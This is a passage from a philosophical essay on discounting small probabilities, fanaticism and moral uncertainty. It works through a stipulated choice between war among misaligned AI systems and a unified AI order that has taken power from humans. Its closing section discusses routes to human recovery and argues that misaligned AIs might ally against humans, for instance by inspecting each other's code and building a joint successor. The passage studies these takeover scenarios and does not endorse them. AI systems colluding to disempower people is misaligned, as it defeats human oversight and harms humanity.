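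Bernoulli's rule needs a threshold, and Kosonen reports three proposals, from the French naturalist Buffon, the French mathematician Condorcet and, more recently, Bradley Monton.

| Proponent | Ignore probabilities below | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man has about this chance of dying within a day, and reasonable people ignore it |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | A 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day exceeds a 37-year-old's by this much, and the difference keeps nobody awake |
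| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Nobody need worry that a fair coin will land tails 50 times in a row |

Buffon and Condorcet would both ignore a one-in-a-million chance of recovery, and so prefer the unified AI order. Monton's threshold is about two billion times lower than that chance. He would therefore refuse to pay Bostrom's mugger, whom Pascal gave one chance in 10 quadrillion of keeping his promise, but would still count the chance of recovery. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) argues that people who maximise expected utility will in some situations needlessly end up, with high probability, poor and close to death. Someone could make a similar objection to choosing AI conflict, which would probably kill everyone. But Monton regards the threshold as subjective within reason, and a person who adopted his own threshold would still choose the conflict if V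 were large enough.

Nick Smith's version is weaker still. He holds that people may rationally ignore small probabilities but don't have to. He uses the idea mainly to put a sensible value on the Pasadena game, a gamble with infinitely many outcomes and no unique expected value. As Kosonen notes, Smith lets the threshold fall below every relevant probability when a gamble has finitely many outcomes. AI conflict as set up here has three, so Smith's view may give no reason to refuse it. The best-known modern defenders of discounting are therefore less opposed to this gamble than one might expect.

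### Outcomes, states and tails

The simplest form, outcome discounting, drops any outcome whose probability is below the threshold, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and compares expected values. If the threshold is one in 100,000, the one-in-a-million chance of recovery in the stipulated example drops out. Conflict is then worth about 0.25d and the unified order 0.75d, however large V is.

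Now suppose that conflict offers a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of recovery, with the same 75% risk of extinction. Recovery counts in full, and conflict is better if V is more than about 45,456 times d.

State discounting instead ignores improbable states of the world, where a state determines what each available option would lead to. Suppose humans would recover only if a huge solar storm wrecked the machines' data centres during the war, and such a storm has a one-in-a-million chance. State discounting ignores the storm. It would still ignore the storm if humans also had a 10% chance of recovering without one, whereas outcome discounting would count the whole 10.0001% chance of recovery.

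Beckstead and Thomas set out a third form, tail discounting. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and then ignores a slice at each end, with each slice having a total probability equal to the threshold. The ignored slices matter only as tiebreakers. If conflict offers a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of recovery, the calculation looks like this before rescaling:

| Outcome | Probability under AI conflict | Part that counts |
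|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 75% | 74.999% |
| Disempowered survival | 24.9989% | 24.9989% |
| Recovery | 0.0011% | 0.0001% |

Only a one-in-a-million chance of recovery is left, so V must exceed about 500,001 times d, far more than under outcome discounting. If the chance of recovery was one in a million to begin with, discarding the top slice removes all of it, and the unified order is better whatever V is.

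### Several routes to recovery

The verdict of outcome discounting can depend on how finely the outcomes of a war are described. Humans might recover from a war among AI systems in several ways. Survivors in remote shelters could outlast the machines, or the winning system could break down years later. Suppose there are five such routes, each with a 0.4-in-100,000 chance. Outcome discounting ignores all five if they count as separate outcomes. If they count as one outcome called "recovery", the total is 2 in 100,000, and conflict is the better choice once V is more than 25,001 times d.

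Disempowered survival could also take countless forms, each with a tiny probability, so if outcomes are described in enough detail, every one falls below the threshold. Kosonen considers treating outcomes as the same if a person is indifferent between them. This would combine the five routes if they led to equally good civilisations, but they would separate again if each civilisation had one more happy day than the last. Beckstead and Thomas give an extreme case in which the prize is a random length of happy life between zero and one year. Every exact length has probability zero, so lowering the threshold doesn't help.

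Tail discounting avoids this problem because it depends on how likely people are to do at least this well. The chance of recovery is 2 in 100,000 however many routes lead to it, and half of that chance remains after the discounting.

However, the surviving half contains the less valuable recoveries. Suppose humans have a 1-in-100,000 chance of a recovery worth 10,000 times d, and an equal chance of one worth a billion times d. Under expected value theory, conflict is worth about 10,000d, nearly all of it from the better recovery. Tail discounting ignores that recovery, which leaves conflict worth about 0.35d, so the unified order is the better choice. A supporter of the war would have to show that the less valuable recoveries were enough to justify it.

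### Extra chances that lower an option's rank

Critics including the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs object that ignoring small probabilities violates dominance, the principle that an option is better if it turns out at least as well in every case and better in some. Suppose humans are certain to survive under a unified order, and a free precaution would also give them a one-in-a-million chance of recovery. Outcome discounting treats taking the precaution and skipping it as equally good.

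In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) describes related problems with excluding improbable states. People who exclude them become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and an equally unlikely but much worse one. They also refuse every bet on an excluded state. If an AI war had already begun, people who excluded recovery would see no point in storing seeds or books for any survivors.

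A natural repair is to let small probabilities break ties. The free precaution is then better than nothing, though it stops being worthwhile as soon as it costs a penny. Kosonen shows that outcome discounting can violate dominance even with this repair. Here is the example with survival and recovery in place of prizes of $10 and $100, and an artificially high threshold of 3%:

| Probability | War A | War B |
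|---|---|---|
| 49% | Survival | Survival |
| 1% | Survival | Recovery |
| 1% | Recovery | Recovery |
| 49% | Extinction | Extinction |

War B is at least as good in every row and better in one. But recovery has only a 1% chance in war A and a 2% chance in war B, so outcome discounting drops it from both. After rescaling, the chance of survival is 50/99 in war A and 49/98 in war B. War A ranks slightly higher because war B's extra chance of recovery replaced some of its chance of survival.

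State discounting ignores both middle rows, which leaves a tie, and the tiebreaker favours war B. But it goes wrong in a variant where the two options depend on separate coin tosses. Tail discounting handles both cases, which makes it the most promising of the three. It trims 3% from each end, leaving 46% extinction and 48% survival in each war, and then breaks the tie in favour of war B.

### When recovery already has a fair chance

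Tail discounting offers no protection if recovery is reasonably likely either way. Suppose the chance of recovery is 5% under the unified order and 5.001% under conflict, while the risks of extinction remain 25% and 75%. With a threshold of one in 100,000, trimming leaves recovery chances of 4.999% and 5%. The difference between them still counts in full, so conflict is better when V is more than 50,001 times d, just as in expected value theory.

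If the same war raised the chance of recovery from zero to 0.001%, tail discounting would reject it for any V. Tarsney also points out that tail discounting is exactly as fanatical as expected value theory about efforts to lower the risk of human extinction very slightly from one half. A one-in-100,000 chance of recovery under the unified order is enough to remove tail discounting's protection against fanaticism, just as a 5% chance is.

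Kosonen points out that, under tail discounting, Pascal should pay the mugger if he already has, for unrelated reasons, a non-negligible chance of something as good as the mugger's prize. This is awkward if an AI system is offering to help humans in return for starting a war. People who thought they might recover anyway would have to give full weight to even a tiny improvement in their chances that the AI system offered.

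State discounting can sometimes avoid this. If conflict led to recovery in every state where the unified order would, plus one more with a probability of one in a million, state discounting would ignore the extra state. But conflict and the unified order would probably lead to recovery in different circumstances. If recovery under one were independent of recovery under the other, there would be about a 4.75% chance that humans would recover only under conflict, and about the same chance that they would recover only under the unified order. Neither possibility is improbable enough to ignore, so the tiny difference between their probabilities would count again.

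State discounting can also produce preferences that go round in a circle. In an example from Kosonen, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the threshold is 2%:

| Number | Ticket A | Ticket B | Ticket C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $10 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $10 | $1 |
| 3 to 100 | $0 | $10 | $1 |

- A is better than B. In this comparison the numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a probability of 2%, which is just enough to count, and A has an expected value of $20.
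- B is better than C. The number 1 is now a state on its own, with a probability of 1%, so only the comparison between $10 and $1 matters.
- C is better than A. The numbers 1 and 2 are separate states, both too improbable to count, and otherwise C pays $1 and A pays nothing.

Considering all three tickets at once removes the cycle, because the numbers 1 and 2 are then separate states and B is best. But if C is no longer for sale, A becomes better than B. On this approach, a third policy that nobody would adopt could reverse the choice between AI conflict and a unified order.

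Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that the difficulty is general. Some lotteries have only improbable outcomes, none of which people should ignore, so anyone who discounts needs a procedure for deciding what to leave out. Cibinel argues that every precise procedure either leads to fanatical verdicts or makes preferences cyclic. Tail discounting leads to fanatical verdicts when recovery already has a fair chance, and the three tickets illustrate cyclic preferences. Quantile discounting, a variant that Tarsney describes, also ignores small shifts in middling probabilities, but it makes preferences cyclic.

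People can accept the fanatical side of the dilemma without it affecting this decision, but only if they are very confident that a unified order would leave humans with practically no chance of recovery.

### Just above and just below the threshold

Suppose one war offers a 0.99-in-100,000 chance of a flourishing human galaxy, another offers a 1.01-in-100,000 chance of freedom for a single village, and both otherwise kill everyone. Tail discounting with a threshold of one in 100,000 favours the war for the village. Beckstead and Thomas call this "threshold timidity": a payoff with a probability below the threshold is never better than a positive payoff with a probability above it, however close the two probabilities are.

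Outcome discounting has the same abrupt jump. If V is 10 million times d and failure means extinction, a war with a 0.99-in-100,000 chance of recovery is worth nothing, while one with a 1-in-100,000 chance is worth 100d. On this view, people should refuse the first war even if the alternative is one guaranteed pleasant day followed by near-certain extinction, and accept the second even if the alternative is guaranteed survival under AI rule. Expected value theory values the wars almost equally, at 99d and 100d. Estimates of the chance of recovery could easily be off by more than 1%, so it is hard to accept that such a small difference should matter so much.

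A defender can say that the threshold is vague, just as it is vague which long shots are objectionable. Beckstead and Thomas mention this reply, and Kosonen thinks it may help somewhat. Monton discusses another option, which is to give reduced weight to probabilities just above the threshold. This makes the jump smaller, but a larger payoff can still make up for the reduced weight. If a 1.1-in-100,000 chance counted for a tenth as much, V would have to be about ten times larger to justify the war.

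Neither reply helps with chances well above the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas note that a bet with a probability of 0.000011 is hardly less objectionable than one with a probability of 0.00001. They see no way to set a threshold that excludes all the objectionable long shots and nothing else. A threshold high enough to exclude every unattractive war would also exclude risks that sensible people insure against.

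### Small chances that add up

Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson object that people who keep ignoring small risks of catastrophe can make catastrophe almost inevitable in the long run. If a society accepts an extra extinction risk of 0.9 in 100,000 with each routine decision of some kind, it has about a 59% chance of dying out over 100,000 such decisions.

Small chances of success add up too. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, although firing every system would probably have stopped it. Survivors of an AI war could be in the same position. If 100,000 scattered groups each had a 0.9-in-100,000 chance of disabling the victorious machines, at least one would probably succeed if they all tried.

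Smith and Monton reply to a related objection from Isaacs by saying that people should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. This is sensible for routine risks and for the scattered survivors, but it could revive the case for AI conflict. Suppose a million civilisations in distant galaxies face the same choice, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of recovery. If they all choose war, there is about a 63% chance that at least one recovers, which is not negligible. If humanity is the only civilisation facing the choice, the chance remains one in a million and people can ignore it.

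So whether humans should start the war would depend on what choices aliens face, even though humans and aliens cannot affect each other. Kosonen regards this as a serious drawback. Russell's proof that distant events must sometimes matter does not justify this dependence, because the proof uses correlated events, and here the civilisations' chances are independent.

Small risks also add up across people. In another of Kosonen's cases, someone fires a gun into the air during a celebration. Everyone in the crowd enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but the bullet will very probably hit someone. Applying the threshold to each person separately makes the shot better for everyone. Condemning the shot requires applying the threshold to the crowd as a whole and accepting that an option can be worse overall even though it is better for each person.

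The same goes for an agreement that gives each of eight billion people a moment's pleasure in exchange for a one-in-a-million risk of death, since about 8,000 of them would die.

### A money pump

A trader can also get people who use tail discounting to pay for something they could have kept for free. Kosonen adapts this money pump from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. Suppose a person uses tail discounting with a threshold of 1%.

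1. The person holds a ticket with a 98% chance of paying $1. In the other 2% of cases, a coin toss decides whether they win $1 or lose $1,000,000. Overall, they have a 99% chance of winning $1 and a 1% chance of losing a million.
2. A trader promises that if the coin toss becomes necessary, the person may cancel it and get nothing. They would certainly cancel it, because by then the chance of losing a million would be 50%, far above the threshold.
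3. The person foresees this. If they wait, they effectively have a 98% chance of $1 and a 2% chance of nothing, which tail discounting values at about 99 cents. It values the original ticket at a full dollar, because the possible loss falls entirely within the worst 1% of outcomes.
4. The trader offers to withdraw the promise for half a cent, and the person agrees.

The person now has the original ticket and half a cent less, having paid to give up their only protection against losing a million dollars. They could have had the same ticket for nothing by refusing to pay and then refusing to cancel the coin toss.

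One possible response is resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. The person could plan to go through with the coin toss and refuse the trader's first offer. But then they would be risking a million dollars for one dollar when they could walk away. Kosonen finds this untenable, especially since the example works with a loss of any size and with odds of losing as close to certainty as you like.

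The preference in the third step is troubling even if no trader ever appears. With a threshold of one in 100,000, people would choose a treaty with a one-in-100,000 risk of human extinction over a safe one to make some trivial benefit slightly more likely. Tail discounting would protect them from an AI system that offered a tiny chance of paradise, but they would still ignore a tiny chance of extinction in the terms of an offer.

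A defender of discounting could answer that calling this preference irrational assumes that discounting is wrong. That is a fair reply to the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't make the treaty more attractive. A better defence is that traders can exploit fanatics too. However, that requires gambles with infinitely many possible prizes, whereas this money pump requires only a ticket and a coin.

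### What discounting implies for the far future

Kosonen argues that ignoring very small probabilities doesn't undermine longtermism, the view that the most important decisions matter mainly because of their effects on the far future. It might seem to, because longtermists often argue that so many people could live in the future that even a tiny chance of helping them outweighs what we can do for people today. But Kosonen says that ignoring small probabilities may change what longtermists should work on. For instance, it would let them set aside Pascal's wager if they gave heaven a low enough probability.

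Longtermists who use tail discounting could spend heavily on preventing an AI takeover but refuse to fight a war for a tiny chance of reversing one. Suppose humans still have control and an even chance of keeping it. Work that raises this chance by one in a million counts in full under tail discounting, because it slightly changes a middling probability. But if humans have already lost control and would have no chance of recovery without a war, the one-in-a-million chance that a war would give them counts for nothing.

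State discounting makes the preventive work harder to justify. If one person's contribution has only a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether humans keep control, that person can ignore that chance, and so can everyone else. To justify the work, they would have to consider what they could achieve together, as the operators of the asteroid defences should. They would then have to explain why humanity shouldn't also count the choices of other civilisations when it decides whether to start a war.

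## Views on which neither choice is required

Reason might neither require nor forbid wild gambles, a position Tarsney calls permissivism. So people who find fanaticism unbelievable need not conclude, as some do, that reason forbids these gambles. A permissivist can think that neither starting an AI war for a one-in-a-million chance of recovery nor refusing to start one would be a mistake.

The objections to fanaticism don't show that everyone must turn down long shots. They do give a good reason not to be a fanatic, since a fanatic has to value some gambles above every one of their prizes. Even anti-fanaticism might not rule out this war, because it claims only that some sure goods are too valuable to risk for a tiny chance of something better. Life under AI rule may not be one of those goods, even if a flourishing world is.

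### Tiny probabilities and tiny differences

With ε set at one in 1,000, Tarsney's two choices, one about a tiny probability and one about a tiny change to a middling probability, look like this:

| Choice | Probability | Safe option | Long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny probability | 99.8% | 1 | 0 |
| | 0.2% | 1 | 1,000 |
| Tiny difference | 49.9% | 1,001 | 0 |
| | 50.1% | 1 | 1,000 |

In the lower half of the table, nothing is improbable, and the long shot only makes the good outcome 0.2 percentage points more likely.

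The stipulated AI war is a gamble on a tiny probability, as is clearest in the cases where war changes the outcome. Suppose that, with or without war, humans would die out in 25% of cases and survive under AI rule in 24.9999%. In the remaining 50.0001%, the unified order guarantees survival, while war gives about a two-in-a-million chance of recovery and otherwise kills everyone.

If a unified order might collapse on its own and leave humans free, the chance of human recovery is already substantial, and war changes it only slightly. The same can be true for people who care about something broader than human recovery. Someone who wants some free civilisation to fill the galaxy, human or not, may think this has a 30% chance without war, and that war would raise it by less than one in a million.

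Tarsney defines a general form of anti-fanaticism that covers both kinds of gamble. Under it, there is some improvement and some small probability for which people must always prefer improving every outcome by that amount to shifting that much probability, or less, from a worse outcome to a better one. This applies whatever the two outcomes are and however likely the better one already is.

### A cycle in four steps

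Tarsney proves that general anti-fanaticism conflicts with three principles that are very hard to deny:

- **Acyclicity:** if someone prefers B to A, C to B and D to C, they don't prefer A to D. The same goes for longer chains.
- **Minimal dominance:** if one outcome is better than another, people must prefer getting the better one for certain to getting the worse one for certain.
- **No best outcome:** every outcome could be at least a little better.

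Setting the anti-fanatic's small probability at one third makes it far too high, but keeps the proof and its table short. Each level below stands for one improvement, such as another good century for everyone. The three states are equally likely.

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

1. Start with a two-thirds chance of level 4 and a one-third chance of level 0. Shifting the last third up to level 4 gives A, while improving every outcome by one level gives B. The anti-fanatic must prefer B to A.
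2. Start with a one-third chance of level 5 and a two-thirds chance of level 1. Shifting a third from level 1 to level 5 gives B, and improving every outcome gives C. The anti-fanatic must prefer C to B.
3. Start with level 2 for certain. Shifting a third up to level 6 gives C, and improving every outcome gives D. The anti-fanatic must prefer D to C.
4. But A guarantees level 4 and D guarantees level 3, so by minimal dominance the anti-fanatic must prefer A to D. Their preferences now go round in a circle.

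If the small probability is one in a million, the chain has a million trades. With each trade, the person gains one level in almost every state and loses about a million levels in one state. After the last trade, they are certain to be one level worse off than at the start. A parallel proof for terrible outcomes uses the principle that every outcome could be worse.

Tarsney compares this to an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose a million people make a million choices between giving one of them an extra year of life and giving everyone an extra minute. If they always choose the year, and each person receives it once, everyone gains a year, but the minutes would have given everyone almost two. People who object to adding up small benefits can sometimes deny that many small benefits amount to a large one, as they might with licks of a lollipop. Anti-fanatics can't reply this way,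 because a million shifts in probability of one in a million obviously add up to certainty.

### Where the usual theories break the chain

Bounded utility and tail discounting never produce cycles, so the theorem implies that neither is fully anti-fanatical. In the table below, levels 1, 2 and 3 have utilities of 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8, and so on towards a ceiling of 1. Tail discounting there ignores the best and worst thirds of each prospect, which leaves only the middle outcome.

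| Prospect | Expected bounded utility | Value after tail discounting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 4 |
| B | 0.81 | 5 |
| C | 0.83 | 2 |
| D | 0.88 | 3 |

Bounded utility rules out the first trade in the chain. A is already close to the upper bound on utility, so an extra level adds very little and doesn't make up for a one-third chance of falling to level 1. Tail discounting allows that trade but rules out the next one, from B to C, because it lowers the middle outcome from 5 to 2. In both cases, the theory ranks a small shift in probability above a sure improvement.

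A defender of bounded utility could avoid this by making utility constant above some point. Tarsney gives the example of a theory that assigns the highest possible utility to any outcome at least as good as a trillion people living long, happy lives. This violates minimal dominance, because it doesn't require people to prefer better outcomes above that point, and he doesn't find it at all plausible. Under this theory, a recovered civilisation of a trillion such people would justify exactly as much extinction risk as one a billion times larger.

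Tarsney constructs quantile discounting as the most natural way to satisfy general anti-fanaticism. It compares two options percentile by percentile, from their worst outcomes to their best. If one option is better only over a tiny range of percentiles, and the other is better over a large enough range, the second ranks higher.

Suppose, as before, that the unified order has a 25% risk of extinction and a 5% chance of recovery, while war has a 75% risk of extinction and a 5.001% chance of recovery. If each option's outcomes are ranked from worst to best, the order gives survival and war gives extinction between the 25th and 75th percentiles. War gives a better outcome over only 0.001% of the range, so someone who ignores ranges that small prefers the order however valuable recovery is. Tail discounting would favour war here if recovery were valuable enough.

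A drawback of quantile discounting is that its preferences can form a cycle. In the four-prospect table, it prefers B to A, C to B and D to C, because each is better than the one before over two thirds of the percentiles. With a threshold of one in 100,000, however, the shortest cycle can have tens of thousands of steps. This is somewhat reassuring for someone who will make only one decision about an AI war, but it is still odd to base that decision on preferences that can't all be satisfied.

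### Having no preference

If people had to rank every pair of prospects, the same table would support a weak kind of fanaticism. Anyone with complete and transitive preferences who prefers A to D must also prefer A to B, B to C, or C to D, and each of these is a preference for a shift in probability over a sure improvement. Tarsney is inclined to reject the requirement to rank every pair and instead let preferences be incomplete, so that a person may have no preference between two prospects without considering them equally good. Someone who considered the two worlds equally good would prefer the unified order if it became slightly safer, but someone with no preference might still have none after the chance of survival rose from 75% to 75.1%.

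Allowing incomplete preferences doesn't remove every reason to take long shots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes an argument that still applies. Suppose an AI order could either free one random person out of a million or offer a one-in-a-million chance of freeing them all, with slightly better lives. Each person has the same chance of freedom either way, but a better life if freed by the long shot, so the long shot is better for each of them. If that makes it better overall, and if it doesn't matter which person is freed, then the long shot is also better than freeing a particular person for certain. The argument doesn't extend easily to AI conflict, because conflict raises everyone's risk of death by 50 percentage points.

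To avoid losing out over a series of choices, Tarsney suggests that people treat each choice as a new preference and stick to it. Suppose someone begins with only one preference in the four-prospect table, for A over D:

1. They swap A for B, and from then on prefer B to A.
2. They swap B for C, and now prefer C to B, and so also to A and D.
3. They must refuse to swap C for D.

Their first two anti-fanatical choices are coherent. But the third commits them to keeping a one-third chance of level 6, with level 2 otherwise, when they could have level 3 for certain. With a threshold of one in a million, they could make 999,999 cautious choices in a row, after which their caution would commit them to preferring a one-in-a-million chance of a huge gain to a small sure improvement.

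Suppose a human council has no preference between war and the unified order when V is a million times d, and chooses the order. That choice is coherent, and it commits the council to preferring that order to that war. It can't later choose a war with worse odds or a smaller prize over the same order. It can still choose a war with better odds. It can also choose the original war over an order with only a 60% chance of survival, since it has never compared those two.

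The council would also be bound by its past decisions to take risks. If it had accepted 13,809 of the devil's trades, it would have committed itself to preferring the resulting one-in-a-million gamble to the certain survival it started with.

None of this helps much with a single irreversible choice. If the council has made no relevant choices before, it can choose either world. Afterwards its new preference may have no more choices to constrain, because humans are either extinct or powerless. Ordinary past decisions rarely constrain the choice either, because a prospect in Tarsney's framework covers everything of value that might happen, and people almost never face exactly the same prospects twice.

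Incomplete preferences therefore answer the charge of irrationality, but they don't determine what the council should do. Tarsney also admits that someone who is as anti-fanatical as consistency allows might be unreasonable, even if they aren't obviously irrational. Reasons from outside decision theory, such as whether the people who would die in the war had agreed to it, could then decide the matter.

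### When only dominance binds

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney proposes a separate rule that can guide a single choice. It permits any option unless another stochastically dominates it. Taken alone, the rule is so permissive that it doesn't require people to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving ten. It also permits both choices about AI conflict, because the unified order is more likely to produce at least survival, and war is more likely to produce recovery.

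As in Wilkinson's argument from ancient Egypt, the rule becomes much stricter for people who care about the total value in the universe and are very uncertain about the background value (the value their choice doesn't affect). A risky rescue with a higher expected value can then dominate doing nothing.

Tarsney calculates when this happens for someone who is 95% sure that the background value lies within a range as wide as the value of 1,000 lives:

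| Possible benefit, against a 50% chance of one death | Probability needed for higher expected value | Probability needed for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Saving 2 lives | 25% | About 25.2% |
| Saving 2,000 lives | 0.025% | About 0.3% |

The probability needed for dominance is nearly the same as the one expected value theory requires for the ordinary gamble, but about 12 times the one it requires for the long shot. Below a certain probability, a long shot can't dominate a sure good, however large the prize. Tarsney shows that this threshold is roughly the sure good divided by the interquartile range of the background value (the width of the middle half of its distribution). So if the alternative is saving 100 lives for certain, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one in a billion is probably required when the interquartile range is well above 10^11 lives. A cut of one in 10^30 would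 probably be optional.

The same reasoning applies to the stipulated AI war. Let B be the unknown value of everything else in the universe, and suppose that it has nothing to do with how the war would go. If recovery is enormously valuable, war dominates the unified order when, for every target x,

0.000001 · P(B < x − d) ≥ 0.5 · P(x − d ≤ B < x).

The left side is the chance that only recovery could reach the target and that humans do recover. The right side is the chance that survival would be enough, multiplied by the 50 percentage points by which war lowers the chance of survival. With the Laplace distribution Tarsney uses, the interquartile range must be at least about 700,000 times d. If d is worth just one generation of ten billion good lives, the range must be at least about 7 × 10^15 lives, which is 70,000 times the figure in his example about saving 100 lives.

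People could easily be that uncertain. Tarsney notes that the size of the universe has no known upper limit, and cites an estimate that it is at least 7.7 times larger than the part we can observe. Nobody knows how much of it is inhabited either. For someone who counts all of this impartially, war could be required when V is enormous. But if V were only 100,000 times d, the same uncertainty would require the unified order, because dominance mostly agrees with expected value when the background uncertainty is wide enough.

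The threshold also depends on how much a person gives up, so a long shot is harder to refuse when it requires a smaller sacrifice. Bostrom's Pascal can keep his wallet if he cares only about his own happy days, since his uncertainty about those is small. An impartial person whose uncertainty is wide enough that they must choose the AI war would also have to give up one happy day for a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Tarsney accepts such results, arguing that the case for dominance is much stronger than anyone's intuitions about Pascalian gambles.

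That reply is reasonable if the background is independent, but the background may not be, since other civilisations that built AI systems could have had the same luck in their own wars. People who care only about humanity's future, by contrast, have little background uncertainty because this choice determines most of what they care about, so they may choose either world.

### Uncertainty about the theories themselves

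A person may also be unsure whether fanaticism, bounded utility or permissivism is correct. Beckstead and Thomas use Harsanyi's theorem to argue that this uncertainty could make the person reckless. Their argument applies only if the person and all the candidate theories rank simple prospects completely, so it doesn't affect someone with incomplete preferences. It is still a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete ranking.

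A theory with 1% of a person's credence could settle the choice about AI conflict. The example below gives values in units of d and assumes that the theories share a common scale.

| Theory | Credence | AI conflict | Unified AI order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery is worth at most 2d | 60% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Recovery is worth 100,000d | 39% | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Recovery is worth a billion d | 1% | 1,000.25 | 0.75 |
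| Average weighted by credence | | 10.29 | 0.75 |

War scores higher on average even though theories with 99% of the credence oppose it. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) describe a firefighting robot with the same problem. Utilitarianism has 99% of the robot's credence and slightly favours breaking down a door behind which four people may be trapped. A duty-based theory with 1% strongly favours helping one person who is visibly in danger. The robot helps that person because the duty-based theory assigns much larger numbers. They prove that averaging is fanatical in the most extreme sense they define.

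They propose two replacements. A trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme evaluations before averaging, and the highest median compares each option's middle evaluation, weighted by credence. If the trimmed mean drops 1% at each end, both favour the unified order in the table. But if credence in the third theory rose from 1% to 2%, half of it would remain after trimming, and the trimmed mean would favour war again, just as tail discounting can fail if recovery becomes slightly more likely. The median is more robust, and Szabo and colleagues prove that it isn't fanatical. However, it can ignore a 49% credence that an action would be an atrocity.

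My Favourite Theory, the older proposal to follow whichever theory seems most likely, also favours the unified order here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that if people count slightly different theories separately, their favourite may have less than 1% of their credence. There would be many such theories, each assigning recovery a slightly different value. Johan Gustafsson, who had defended the proposal, gave it up in 2022 because it can recommend a series of choices that is worse than an available alternative according to every theory the person takes seriously.

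My Favourite Option instead recommends the option most likely to be permissible, and it can take permissivism into account. Suppose someone gives 40% credence to permissivism, 35% to theories that require the unified order and 25% to theories that require war. The order has a 75% probability of being permissible and war has 65%, so the rule recommends the order. But it ignores how much is at stake, and it can produce cycles when there are more than two options.

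Another response is to question the common scale. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equally large on every theory. With only two options, each theory then counts in proportion to its credence, and the billion-d theory is outweighed 99 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that rescaling each choice separately can lead to a series of choices that is worse than an alternative on every theory.

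Externalists such as Brian Weatherson think that what people ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, not on how confident people are in each one. On this view, a small credence in recklessness can't require anyone to act recklessly, but people who don't know which theory is true still don't know whether to choose war.

Anyone who combines theories may also be unsure which method of combining them is right. If they handle that uncertainty by averaging too, a small credence in averaging could make them reckless again. Weatherson considers this regress fatal to all such methods. But Philip Trammell showed that under moderately strong assumptions the rival methods eventually agree on a ranking, so a person could know which option is best without knowing which method is right.

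## How likely is human recovery after a war among AI systems?

The examples so far assume that a war among AI systems would add 50 percentage points to the risk of human extinction and one in a million to the chance of recovery. Those figures are useful for comparing theories of risk, but anyone facing the real decision would have to estimate Δe and Δr, and it isn't obvious that either is positive.

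### Routes to recovery

The hope that a war might help humans rests mainly on the idea that AI systems would obstruct each other. Wu quotes a Chinese proverb in which a snipe and a clam fight and the fisherman profits. Rivalry might give people time to recuperate and might also stop an extermination. An AI system has a reason to prevent human extinction if it thinks its rivals would gain more from it. Wu adds that blocking a rival usually takes less time than achieving domination, so a system that makes a breakthrough may still fail to subdue the others.

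Humans could recover only if the AI systems destroyed each other or left a winner too weak to control the surviving people. Humans have one advantage, since they lived without electricity for thousands of years, while AI systems need power stations, chips and cooling. Wu points out that today's systems still depend on human maintenance. A war that destroyed the grid and the chip factories could therefore destroy every AI and leave some farmers alive. But AI systems that already held power would probably have learned to maintain themselves, and the better they were at it, the smaller this advantage would be.

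Humans might also find allies. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions, and suggest that humans could do the same among superintelligences. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the French and Indian War, in which Native Americans fought alongside the French against the British. Over the longer run, though, repeated bargains with Europeans led to Europeans taking over the whole country. A Native leader losing a civil war would offer the British a foothold in return for military aid, and the other side would turn to the French to keep up.

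Much of the case for alliances also assumes that some AI systems are on humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned. A single ruler would then probably be misaligned, but about a tenth of a large population would be aligned and could speak up for humans. If every system is misaligned, as assumed here, then however many systems there are, humans could hope at most for an ally that needs them during the war and may have no use for them afterwards.

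### Why the machines might side with each other

Even an AI that would ally with humans for convenience would have to find them more useful than other AIs, and *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that it probably wouldn't. The essay describes a member of a pre-industrial tribe who tries to play two colonising nations off against each other. The nations hate each other much more than they hate the tribe, but they talk to each other far more often. Each soon learns what the tribe has offered the other, uses that offer in bargaining, and can make a better one. The nations eventually divide the territory between them.

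AI systems could have an even greater advantage in negotiation. If they can inspect each other's code, they could jointly build a successor that pursues a weighted mixture of their goals and give it their resources. Humans couldn't take part in such a treaty because, without a way to verify an AI's goals, they couldn't tell whether the successor would respect their share. In the AI Futures Project scenario, a fourth system plays much the same role as this successor by enforcing a deal among three others.

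This is a good argument against expecting much from alliances, but it is also an argument that the war wouldn't happen. AI systems that good at making deals would probably form a unified order. If they went to war anyway, their bargaining must have failed, perhaps because whichever struck first would gain a decisive advantage. Systems that couldn't trust each other might be somewhat more willing to deal with humans, but they would still need a reason to. One commenter who defends the possibility of an alliance finds that reason in partial alignment, arguing that partly aligned systems would gather around humanity as the Allies gathered around democracy in the Second World War.

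The war would also have to last long enough to do serious damage to the winner. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the first AI defeats the second if

attack time < lag time + defence time.

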